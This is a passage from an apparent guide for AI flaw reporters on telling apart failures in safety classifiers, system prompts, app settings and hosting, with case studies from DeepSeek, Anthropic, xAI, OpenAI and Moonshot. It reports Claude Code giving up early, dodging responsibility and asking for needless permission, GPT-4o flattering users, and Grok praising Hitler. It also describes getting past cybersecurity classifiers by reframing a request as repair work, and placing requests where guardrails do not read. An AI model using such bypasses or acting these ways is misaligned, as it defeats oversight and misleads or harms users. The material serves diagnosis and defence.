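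Anthropic's pages differ on whether the model's own refusals, like classifier blocks, have the stop reason "refusal". According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026), they do, but the newer page on streaming describes them as standard text. The newer page is probably right about current behaviour, but the category can be empty even when a classifier did block the response. A named category is therefore firm evidence of a classifier, while "refusal" without a category is weaker evidence, especially in a record from June.

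When a classifier declines a request, a developer can have Anthropic's API send the same request to another model, often a less capable one. The response then includes the name of the model that answered and marks the point where it took over. If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the second model continues from the text already on the screen, so one answer can come from two models.

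This handover can spoil a controlled comparison. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute model. Those turns carry no `fallback` block, because no classifier declined them, but the usage record still shows the switch in its `fallback_message` entry. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a code calculated from its text, so a tester who replays an identical conversation 50 times may be testing the substitute model after the classifier first declines one. Leaving fallback out of the request is safer, because the API then returns the refusal itself.

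Text that stops mid-sentence is a less reliable sign, because either an output classifier or a length limit can cause it. OpenAI's API gives the length limit a separate reason, "length". Cloud hosts may pass on the provider's fields. For example, AWS documents the same refusal fields for Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock.

People who use an app get less information. OpenAI's help pages describe notices that content can't be shown, and sometimes a button that retries the request with the faster but less capable GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI promises that its coding tool Codex, and later ChatGPT, won't switch models silently "through this control", which leaves open whether other mechanisms might. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company also monitors activity over time for its models that are most capable in cybersecurity, and can temporarily limit access while it reviews an account. A tester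 who repeats a suspicious-looking prompt many times could therefore cause refusals later in the test. The API's safeguards also differ from Codex's.

Sometimes a safeguard weakens an answer and leaves no response field for an outsider to check, so the weakness looks like a limit of the weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it silently reduced the quality of answers to people who wanted help with training advanced language models. After heavy criticism, it began openly sending those requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even with an open fallback, professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they had measured.

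### Identifying a guardrail from outside

Researchers have tried to identify guardrails from a system's behaviour alone, mostly to help security testers choose their next step. A tester or report investigator who mistakes a model's trained refusal for a guardrail's block will work on the wrong layer.

*Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) constructs test inputs for a particular known guardrail, sends them to the product, and infers from the reactions whether the product uses that guardrail and whether it checks the input or the output. The method can identify a specific guardrail, but only from a set of candidates the tester already has. It would presumably miss a classifier that a provider built for its own use and never released.

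Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, assume no prior knowledge of the guardrail. They compare a system's responses to harmless prompts with its responses to prompts likely to trigger a guardrail, looking for differences in technical codes and structure, wording, and timing. According to a separate summary by the AI security company Mindgard, also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026), Mindgard and Lancaster University combined nine guardrails, six ways of blocking and three language models into 162 test systems, and tested each with 40 prompts.

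The method detected a guardrail in all 162 systems and raised no false alarms on systems without one. Checking only response codes and structure found 67% of the guardrails. Having a language model read the responses found 86%, but it also reported a guardrail in 33% of the controls, which had none. On 100 new prompts, the full method distinguished guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. F1 accounts for both missed blocks and false alarms, so a score of 100% means there were none.

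These results come from systems the researchers assembled themselves. A commercial product can have several guardrails from different companies, and their signals may overlap. Timing was also a weak sign of a guardrail, because a model without one sometimes writes a short answer to a malicious prompt and so finishes early.

A person reporting a flaw can use the same kinds of evidence on a smaller scale by recording the response code, exact wording and response time for the failed request and a few ordinary ones. If different questions produce an identical apology, it is probably a fixed sentence from a classifier, though training can also produce standard phrases.

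An evaluator who runs the guardrail knows its fixed sentence in advance, and so can tell which refusals came from it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this to separate a guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals. They put a text guardrail called WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 harmful prompts per condition. When the requests were disguised, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44. The guardrail therefore produced only 41% to 45% of the refusals, though a buyer might credit it with all of them.

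The share fell to zero when the harmful request was in a part of the input that the guardrail doesn't read. Every refusal then came from the models. Two text guardrails also blocked none of 200 harmless inputs in that condition, so they let every input through, harmful or not. A high refusal rate can therefore hide a guardrail that isn't working, and replacing the model with a more compliant one would expose the failure. Attacks on one of the models, Pixtral 12B, succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, and 59% and 61% of the time with the two text guardrails. A guardrail that could read the whole input reduced the success rate to 2%.

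The 99% in the title comes from a mistake in testing. When the evaluators gave the guardrail the plain request behind a disguised prompt, it blocked 98 of 100. A guardrail in a real product never receives that plain request. Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to released test software that stores only one version of each prompt, and found the same gap in four other packages. Anyone judging a vendor's claim that its guardrail would have stopped a reported flaw should ask what text the guardrail received in the test.

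### DeepSeek R1: a filter in the app and steering in the weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that people could use in the company's app or download and run themselves. Users of the app saw answers about Chinese politics appear and then vanish, replaced by a suggestion to talk about something else. Only software outside the weights can do this, because a model can change direction partway through an answer but can't delete text already on the screen.

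Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that a downloaded copy of R1 did not answer freely, even without the app's filter. They collected subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and assembled questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They then removed any question that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. This left about 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or steered.

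The comparison with other models was necessary to tell which refusals were particular to R1. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party was unsuitable because many asked for something that would be harmful in any country. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, also declined about 83% of them.

R1 normally writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, but in its steered answers the reasoning was empty. In 97.3% of these cases it went straight to a standard positive statement about China, and in the other 2.7% it refused outright. The prompts had all already triggered the behaviour, so these percentages don't measure how often R1 steers its answers in general. The empty reasoning is still a useful sign because it appears in the text that the weights produce. The standard statements also show that a repeated formula doesn't prove a separate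 filter is at work.

Someone who tested only the app would blame the filter, which they would never encounter if they tested only the downloaded weights. DeepSeek could remove the filter from its app without changing the output of downloaded copies, and other groups have altered copies of the weights without changing the app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that separating the two is practical only because the weights are public, and that outsiders can't see the boundary in closed models.

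DeepSeek probably intended this behaviour, so a report to DeepSeek would describe a product that works as planned. A company that offers R1 to customers and promises impartial answers would be breaking its own policy, and it can correct its copy or choose another model.

### Claude Fable 5: the report and the order

Anthropic released two products with the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers that blocked such work, in addition to trained refusals and later analysis of misuse. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many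 requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Outsiders cannot directly check Anthropic's statement that the two products share their weights.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days. The most detailed outside account of their report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they presented the task as ordinary repair work, the models did it, and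 the researchers manually turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If Mythos did the review when first asked, the refusal came from Fable 5's extra safeguards, not the weights, and the second request got past those safeguards. Amazon would then have compared the same weights under different safeguards, which few outsiders can do with a closed model. She doesn't give the number of tries or the stop reasons, so this remains an inference.

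Amazon took the report to the US government. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond before the government became involved.

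On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic says a letter followed at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Other Claude models stayed online.

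The order followed from a report about one product's safeguards, but it also removed Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

### Whether it was a flaw

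Anthropic regarded the finding as minor. According to Axios, its officials told the government that the technique was simple, worked with other models and did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In tests Anthropic later published, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and to nothing unique to Mythos.

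The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company doesn't give the number of tries. An open letter signed by about 100 security professionals offers some indirect support, since it made similar claims about other models' abilities, but Moussouris wrote that colleagues who shared her concern had not yet read the Amazon report. The tests indicate that attackers gained little from these particular outputs, but they don't show whether a safeguard failed to stop something it should have stopped, which is the question the report raised.

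Anthropic's later description of its classifiers makes that harder to answer. Anthropic counts repairing simple or already known vulnerabilities as benign, and searching for vulnerabilities that other models can find as low risk. Most of what Amazon obtained fits these two groups. But Anthropic lists developing exploits as high risk and says that it blocks their automatic generation. The one exploit demonstration seems to belong in that group, even though weaker models could produce it too. By Anthropic's own later list, its classifiers should probably have stopped at least this one output. Anthropic could reply that a short script proving that a repair works is a normal part of defence, and the same script can serve as both a test of the repair and an exploit.

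The government's reasoning is known only in outline, mostly from unnamed sources. Sources told Axios that Amazon had gained access to parts of the Mythos model that posed a threat to national security. An official said that the administration didn't regard other models as threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that Haiku could write the same script, because the government was concerned about the power of the model behind the safeguard that had failed. Another source close to the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a prompt repair or pause would have avoided the order.

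Moussouris denied that anyone had bypassed a guardrail. She argued that defenders find faults, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that the prompts worked because they were requests for defence. She also thought that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Her judgement deserves serious consideration because she had read the report and had long experience of disclosure. However, she had read it at Anthropic's invitation and was campaigning against the export controls. Kahn relates that Axios' sources suggested Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer had itself annoyed the administration.

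The disagreement depends partly on evidence that nobody has published. If Moussouris describes the tests correctly, the code contained vulnerabilities that were already known or that the researchers had planted. Success on such code doesn't show whether the same approach would also have found the difficult, unknown vulnerabilities that Mythos was notable for finding. Anthropic says the approach didn't expose any such capability. The government would have learned more from testing Fable 5, Mythos 5 and a weaker model side by side on harder code than from the finding that a weaker model could do the easy cases.

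### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government on the bypass during the second half of June and trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging.

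Anthropic is the only source for all of these results. It published neither the number of tries behind the 99% nor the size of the increase in false alarms. A 99% claim needs at least 300 tries. The figure also covers only one technique, so it doesn't predict how the classifier would handle a different one. Anthropic also writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This verdict was reported in Anthropic's announcement, not by CAISI. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order.

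Moussouris was partly right about the repair. Anthropic could block the technique, but doing so caused more wrongful refusals for programmers, as she had expected. Anthropic's announcement mentions no change to the weights, so the ability to find these vulnerabilities presumably remains in Fable 5 and in Mythos 5, where Anthropic wants its partners to have it.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic opened a channel for reports of further jailbreaks. It also proposed a scale for jailbreak severity from 0 to 4, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. If Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models are correct, the Amazon finding would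 probably score 0.

Developers can also loosen a classifier. In August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions than at launch. Understanding AI had found in June that even "What is protein?" could set off the filters. A tester who reports a wrongful refusal should therefore repeat the request shortly before sending the report.

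## Checking the provider's system prompt and product settings

As with safety classifiers, a model provider can change the system prompt, the default effort level, the memory of earlier chats and the code around the model in its own app without changing the weights, and it can do so within hours. When users notice that the model seems different, many assume that the company has retrained it or replaced it with a cheaper one.

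### What can change around the same weights

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Drew Breunig, who reviewed Claude's 17,000-word system prompt in 2025, found many "hotfixes" for problems discovered after release. One told Claude that Donald Trump was president, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2024. A tester who uses the API, without that line, to ask the same model who the president is may get an outdated answer.

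The default effort setting can also differ between products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company picks a default level for Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and Claude Code sends that level with its requests to Anthropic's API. A developer who sends the same text to the API without naming a level gets the API's own default, which may be higher or lower.

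Memory makes two users' experiences differ even on the same day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a user's stored memory in some cases made ChatGPT more flattering, although the company had no evidence of a general effect. The surrounding code can also change the model's behavior while the weights stay the same. If it drops the model's previous reasoning from the conversation, the model can repeat work or contradict an earlier decision.

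### Testing the prompt and the settings

Here too, the first test is to compare the app with the bare API, but the tester has to match effort and conversation state, which are easy to overlook. The tester should set effort explicitly on both sides. Starting every try in a new conversation gives clean statistics for a single question, but it misses faults that appear only in a long session or after a break. To test for these faults, the tester should replay the whole session on each try, including the break.

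The tester can then change the app's settings one at a time, by raising the effort level, turning off memory, or turning off web search. This keeps the provider's hidden prompt in place, which a test through the API can't do. If raising the effort level solves the problem, the report should give the failure rate at both levels, because other users can make the same change while they wait for a fix.

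If the flaw doesn't appear through the API with matching settings, the system prompt is a likely cause. If the provider publishes the prompt, the tester can paste it into the API and delete one line at a time to look for the cause, a method called ablation. xAI publishes prompts on GitHub for its Grok chat assistant and for the @grok bot, which answers users on X. GitHub stores dated versions, so a tester can compare the text from before and after a failure began. However, the independent researcher Simon Willison noted in July 2025 that xAI updated the collection by hand, so it could lag behind the prompts in use.

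When a provider hasn't published a system prompt, people often ask the chatbot for it, but the chatbot may invent one or reproduce a real prompt from the wrong product. After looking at a prompt that a user had apparently obtained from Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison concluded that Heavy might have found the ordinary version's prompt through a web search. Testers can reduce both risks by switching search off and comparing the text from several new conversations, since an invented prompt will probably vary.

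Finally, the tester should compare the start date of the failure with release notes, prompt versions and the app's version number. A matching date may suggest which layer is at fault but doesn't prove it, because companies often change several layers in one release and don't announce some releases. OpenAI did not proactively announce its GPT-4o update of April 2025 because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had lacked detail.

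### Grok in May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, the @grok bot answered unrelated questions with passages about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. For example, when asked for a baseball player's statistics, it gave them and then added a paragraph about attacks on white farmers.

Before xAI gave any explanation, 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* quoted two researchers' guesses about the cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought that xAI was putting extra text in front of every user's question. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but said that xAI might instead have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on new examples, so heavily that it applied the new pattern everywhere.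 Or xAI might have strengthened the internal activity that represents one concept, as Anthropic did in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

Kellogg (2025) wrote on Bluesky that he saw "no other reasonable explanation" than this last technique. He found Grok's behaviour almost identical to Golden Gate Claude's and thought xAI could have made the change in a day or two.

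xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday. According to the statement in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide*, someone had changed the bot's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, without authorisation, and directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. If this is accurate, Guzdial and Riedl's first guess was right and Kellogg was wrong. Kellogg's evidence, an obsession that appeared quickly, fitted both explanations equally well. A test on another surface would have told more. Since xAI located the change in the prompt of the bot on X, Grok should have answered the baseball question normally elsewhere.

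Grok's output had also attributed the flaw to its prompt, and it gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered text. Platformer warned against trusting this because all chatbots make things up. The flaw did turn out to be in the prompt, but the text Grok produced remained unconfirmed.

xAI did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who often promotes claims about the persecution of white South Africans, but acknowledged that it had no proof. IT-Online lists the remedies that xAI announced. It would publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

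xAI may have been adjusting more than the prompt. In February, X users found an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer in April tests, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or adjusted output probabilities. That is possible, but Grok also searches posts on X, and changes in those posts could have had the same effect.

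### Grok in July 2025

By July outsiders could read xAI's published prompts. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to a prompt change on 7 July. The new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

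Grok's answers became much worse that day. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused its replies in the evening. On 10 July Willison guessed that the two lines about the media and political incorrectness had caused the problem.

xAI blamed other lines. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, describes an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July to a code path upstream of the bot. The update brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations and identified three harmful lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. With these lines,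 xAI found, Grok tended to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful.

Outsiders had therefore been right to blame the system prompt but had blamed the wrong lines. On 12 July Willison corrected his post, noting that the lines xAI blamed were missing from its published prompts. A tester who ran careful ablations on the published prompt would have been testing the wrong instructions, and might have blamed the weights if the failure hadn't appeared. The revised prompt in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* still allowed politically incorrect claims with empirical evidence, so xAI evidently did not consider that permission the main cause.

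xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, but its ablations could not clear the model. Ian Bicking, in a reply that Willison added to his post, objected that a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. PolitiFact also named both Grok's training material and its instructions as causes. To settle this, xAI would have had to try the three lines on other models, as in the four-cell test of the furniture shop's prompt. Its statement mentions no such test, so a combination of the instructions and permissive weights remains plausible.

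Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, searched the internet when someone asked for its surname and found a viral "MechaHitler" meme that the episode had produced. When a user asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's posts first. The Decoder pointed out that Grok 4's published prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison thought the model did it because it had inferred that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July.

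xAI dealt with both problems by adding lines to the prompt. They told Grok to do its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity. No prompt line had asked for either behaviour in the first place. According to The Decoder, xAI also planned to correct the searches for Musk's views in the model itself.

### GPT-4o in April 2025: where a flaw arises and where someone fixes it

Three months earlier, OpenAI had used its system prompt in a similar way. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On 28 April it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

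OpenAI's first fix for ChatGPT's sycophancy was a change to the system prompt, so the prompt looked like the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, then "found an antidote". Willison (2025) obtained both prompts from someone who had extracted them and, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, described the older one as the cause of the sycophancy. It included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, which seemed consistent with that explanation.

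In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI blamed training. During reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably favoured agreeable answers.

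McLaughlin and Willison were therefore wrong about the main cause, though possibly right about a contributing one. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts. OpenAI also said that the Sunday prompt change mitigated much of the negative impact, but not whether the older prompt had made the flaw worse.

A flaw can be mitigated in a different layer from the one where it arose. If a failure stops after a prompt change, the tester knows that the prompt can influence it. To find out whether the old prompt caused the failure, someone would have to run the four-cell test with both prompts and both versions of the weights. ChatGPT users could no longer run that test once OpenAI had completed the rollback.

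Dates would not have settled the question either. A quick fix also does not prove that a prompt was the cause, since OpenAI replaced the whole model in about a day.

A report should therefore record the cause and the fix separately. After a provider announces a fix, the tester should repeat the original input in the app and through the API without the app's prompt. If the app now passes and the API still fails, the fix protects the app's users but not the developers who build on the model. The report should then stay open as a flaw in the weights or in whatever the API adds. The tester should also record the date of the repaired prompt, because a later edit could remove the protective line.

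### Claude Code in 2026

In early 2026 many users of Claude Code complained that its work had deteriorated. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, measured the decline in an analysis that, TechRadar reports, covered over 6,800 coding sessions, nearly 235,000 tool calls and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning. By her count, the number of times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to around 10 a day afterwards.

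Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to control costs or to free computing power for its Mythos model. Anthropic denied this in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) but confirmed that it had changed the default level of reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, named two changes. Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason, in early February, and Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium in early March.

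Anthropic followed with a full account on 23 April. It traced the complaints to three changes in its products and said the API was not affected.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort of medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| A bug that discarded older reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools, and probably faster use of customers' allowances |
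| A prompt line that limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

A tester would have needed a different comparison for each change. For the first, it was enough to raise the effort in Claude Code with its `/effort` command and repeat the task. The second appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, so 50 fresh conversations would have missed it. Here, "the API was not affected" means that the API worked correctly. Claude Code sent an instruction on every turn to keep only the latest block of reasoning, and the API followed it. Other developers' software didn't have this problem unless it sent the same instruction.

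The effect of the third change was probably too small for most outsiders to detect. The change added a line instructing Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final response. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points, for example from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 tries per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it.

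This third fault came from an attempt to curb Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length. Anthropic used training, prompting and changes to how the product displays reasoning, and the prompt line had an unexpectedly large effect on coding. Anyone who mitigates a flaw by changing a different layer should therefore retest ordinary tasks as well as the original failure.

The overlapping dates also made diagnosis harder. Two of the changes were active at once from 26 March to 7 April, and none were active between 10 and 16 April. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, so someone still running an older version after 10 April may have continued to see it. A date without a version number could therefore mislead an investigator.

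Anthropic struggled to find the causes even with full access. It began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through staff use or evaluations. Some employees used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it. OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-4o, which did well in most evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. A provider's statement that its evaluations show no change is therefore a weak reason to close a report that contains a full transcript and a failure rate.

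The users were right that quality had fallen. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models were not to blame. The suspicion about computing power is harder to judge. Anthropic said it lowered the effort because of long delays, but medium effort also uses fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), so the change saved computing power, whatever the motive.

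Anthropic's account also doesn't explain part of Laurenzo's complaint. The rise in her measure after early March fits the change in default effort, but she dated the decline from around February, before any of the three changes. Adaptive thinking began at about that time, and Anthropic does not list it among the causes. Another February change may have affected what users could see. Cherny, posting as bcherny, explained that one setting hid Claude's reasoning from users without reducing it. A tester who sees less reasoning in a transcript should check whether the product has stopped displaying it before concluding that the model is reasoning less.

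## Checking whether the host changed the model's behaviour

In April 2026 Anthropic could rule out its API as the source of Claude Code's decline, but the API had been the source of an earlier decline in quality. For about six weeks in August and September 2025, faults in the software and servers that run Claude made some answers worse. Such faults belong to the host, which in that case was mostly Anthropic. Other companies often host the same model, and each chooses how to run it.

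### What a host can change under the same model name

A host can store each of a model's weights in fewer bits, a practice called quantization. This reduces the memory the model needs and often makes it faster, but its answers change slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared five models with their 8-bit versions on standard benchmarks. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 78.17% at its original precision to 77.84% at 8 bits. The much smaller Llama 3 8B lost more on a mathematics test, falling from 20.43% to 15.24%.

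The chat template is a small file supplied with the model, but it can strongly affect how the model behaves. A chat model reads one long text, and the template turns the list of messages into that text and adds markers to show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares Moonshot AI's own API for its open-weight model Kimi K2 with a copy that an engineer ran on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. On a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and the engineer's copy produced 218.

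The engineer found three causes. For security, vLLM passed the template only the options declared openly in the model's files, so it dropped the option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model continued the user's text and made no tool call. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template printed into the prompt as if it were text. Finally, vLLM's parser, the code that finds tool calls in the model's output, discarded otherwise valid calls if their identifiers were not in one exact format. The model departed from that format mostly when the earlier conversation contained identifiers from another system. Moonshot's API avoids this by rewriting old identifiers before they reach the model.

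After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API has a component that prevents such calls, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's customers were therefore using the published weights plus several corrections that were not included in the download.

The engineer found the largest fault by building the full prompt text separately and sending it to a lower-level endpoint that accepts finished text, instead of sending messages for vLLM to assemble. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault was in how vLLM assembled the prompt, not in the model's weights. Outsiders can run the same test on any host that offers such an endpoint.

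Sampling settings are another common cause. After Moonshot released K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to misused settings. In response, Moonshot fixed the temperature at 1.0 for the model's thinking mode on its own API. Some hosts ignore the requested temperature, as did six of the 36 endpoints for two open-weight models tested in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies.

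A host can also ignore the requested reasoning effort. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the same mathematics competition across many hosts, with the effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores from 93.3% on the best hosts down to 36.7% on CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that treated every request as medium effort. Azure then updated its servers, and its score rose to 93.3%.

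Limits on length also make models perform worse. Some hosts cap the length of the answer, which cuts a reasoning model off before it has finished thinking. In tests of GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the endpoints with the tightest caps scored at most half as much as a proper installation on a set of hard science questions. A host that accepts only a short context truncates long documents.

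Version pinning, which means staying on one fixed version, protects customers from unexpected changes, but it can also preserve a flaw. A host that pinned Kimi K2's files before the correction still has the faulty template, and its customers see a model name that looks right. Azure's case involved the serving software instead of the model's files, so a version number for the weights would not have revealed it.

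| What the host sets | What the tester may see | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Small shifts in wording or accuracy | The precision in the host's model listing, if it gives one |
| Chat template | The model continues the user's text, or seldom calls tools | Build the prompt by hand and send it to a raw text endpoint |
| Sampling | Answers vary too much or too little | Send 20 short prompts at temperature 0 and again at 1 |
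| Reasoning effort | Shallow answers | Compare the token counts at two effort levels |
| Output and context limits | Answers that stop early; missed facts in long documents | Read the stop reason; shorten the document |
| Tool-call parser | Missing calls, or a call written out as ordinary text | Look at the raw output |
| Content filter | A fixed sentence or a filter field in the response | Repeat with another filter setting |

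### Content filters on the three main clouds

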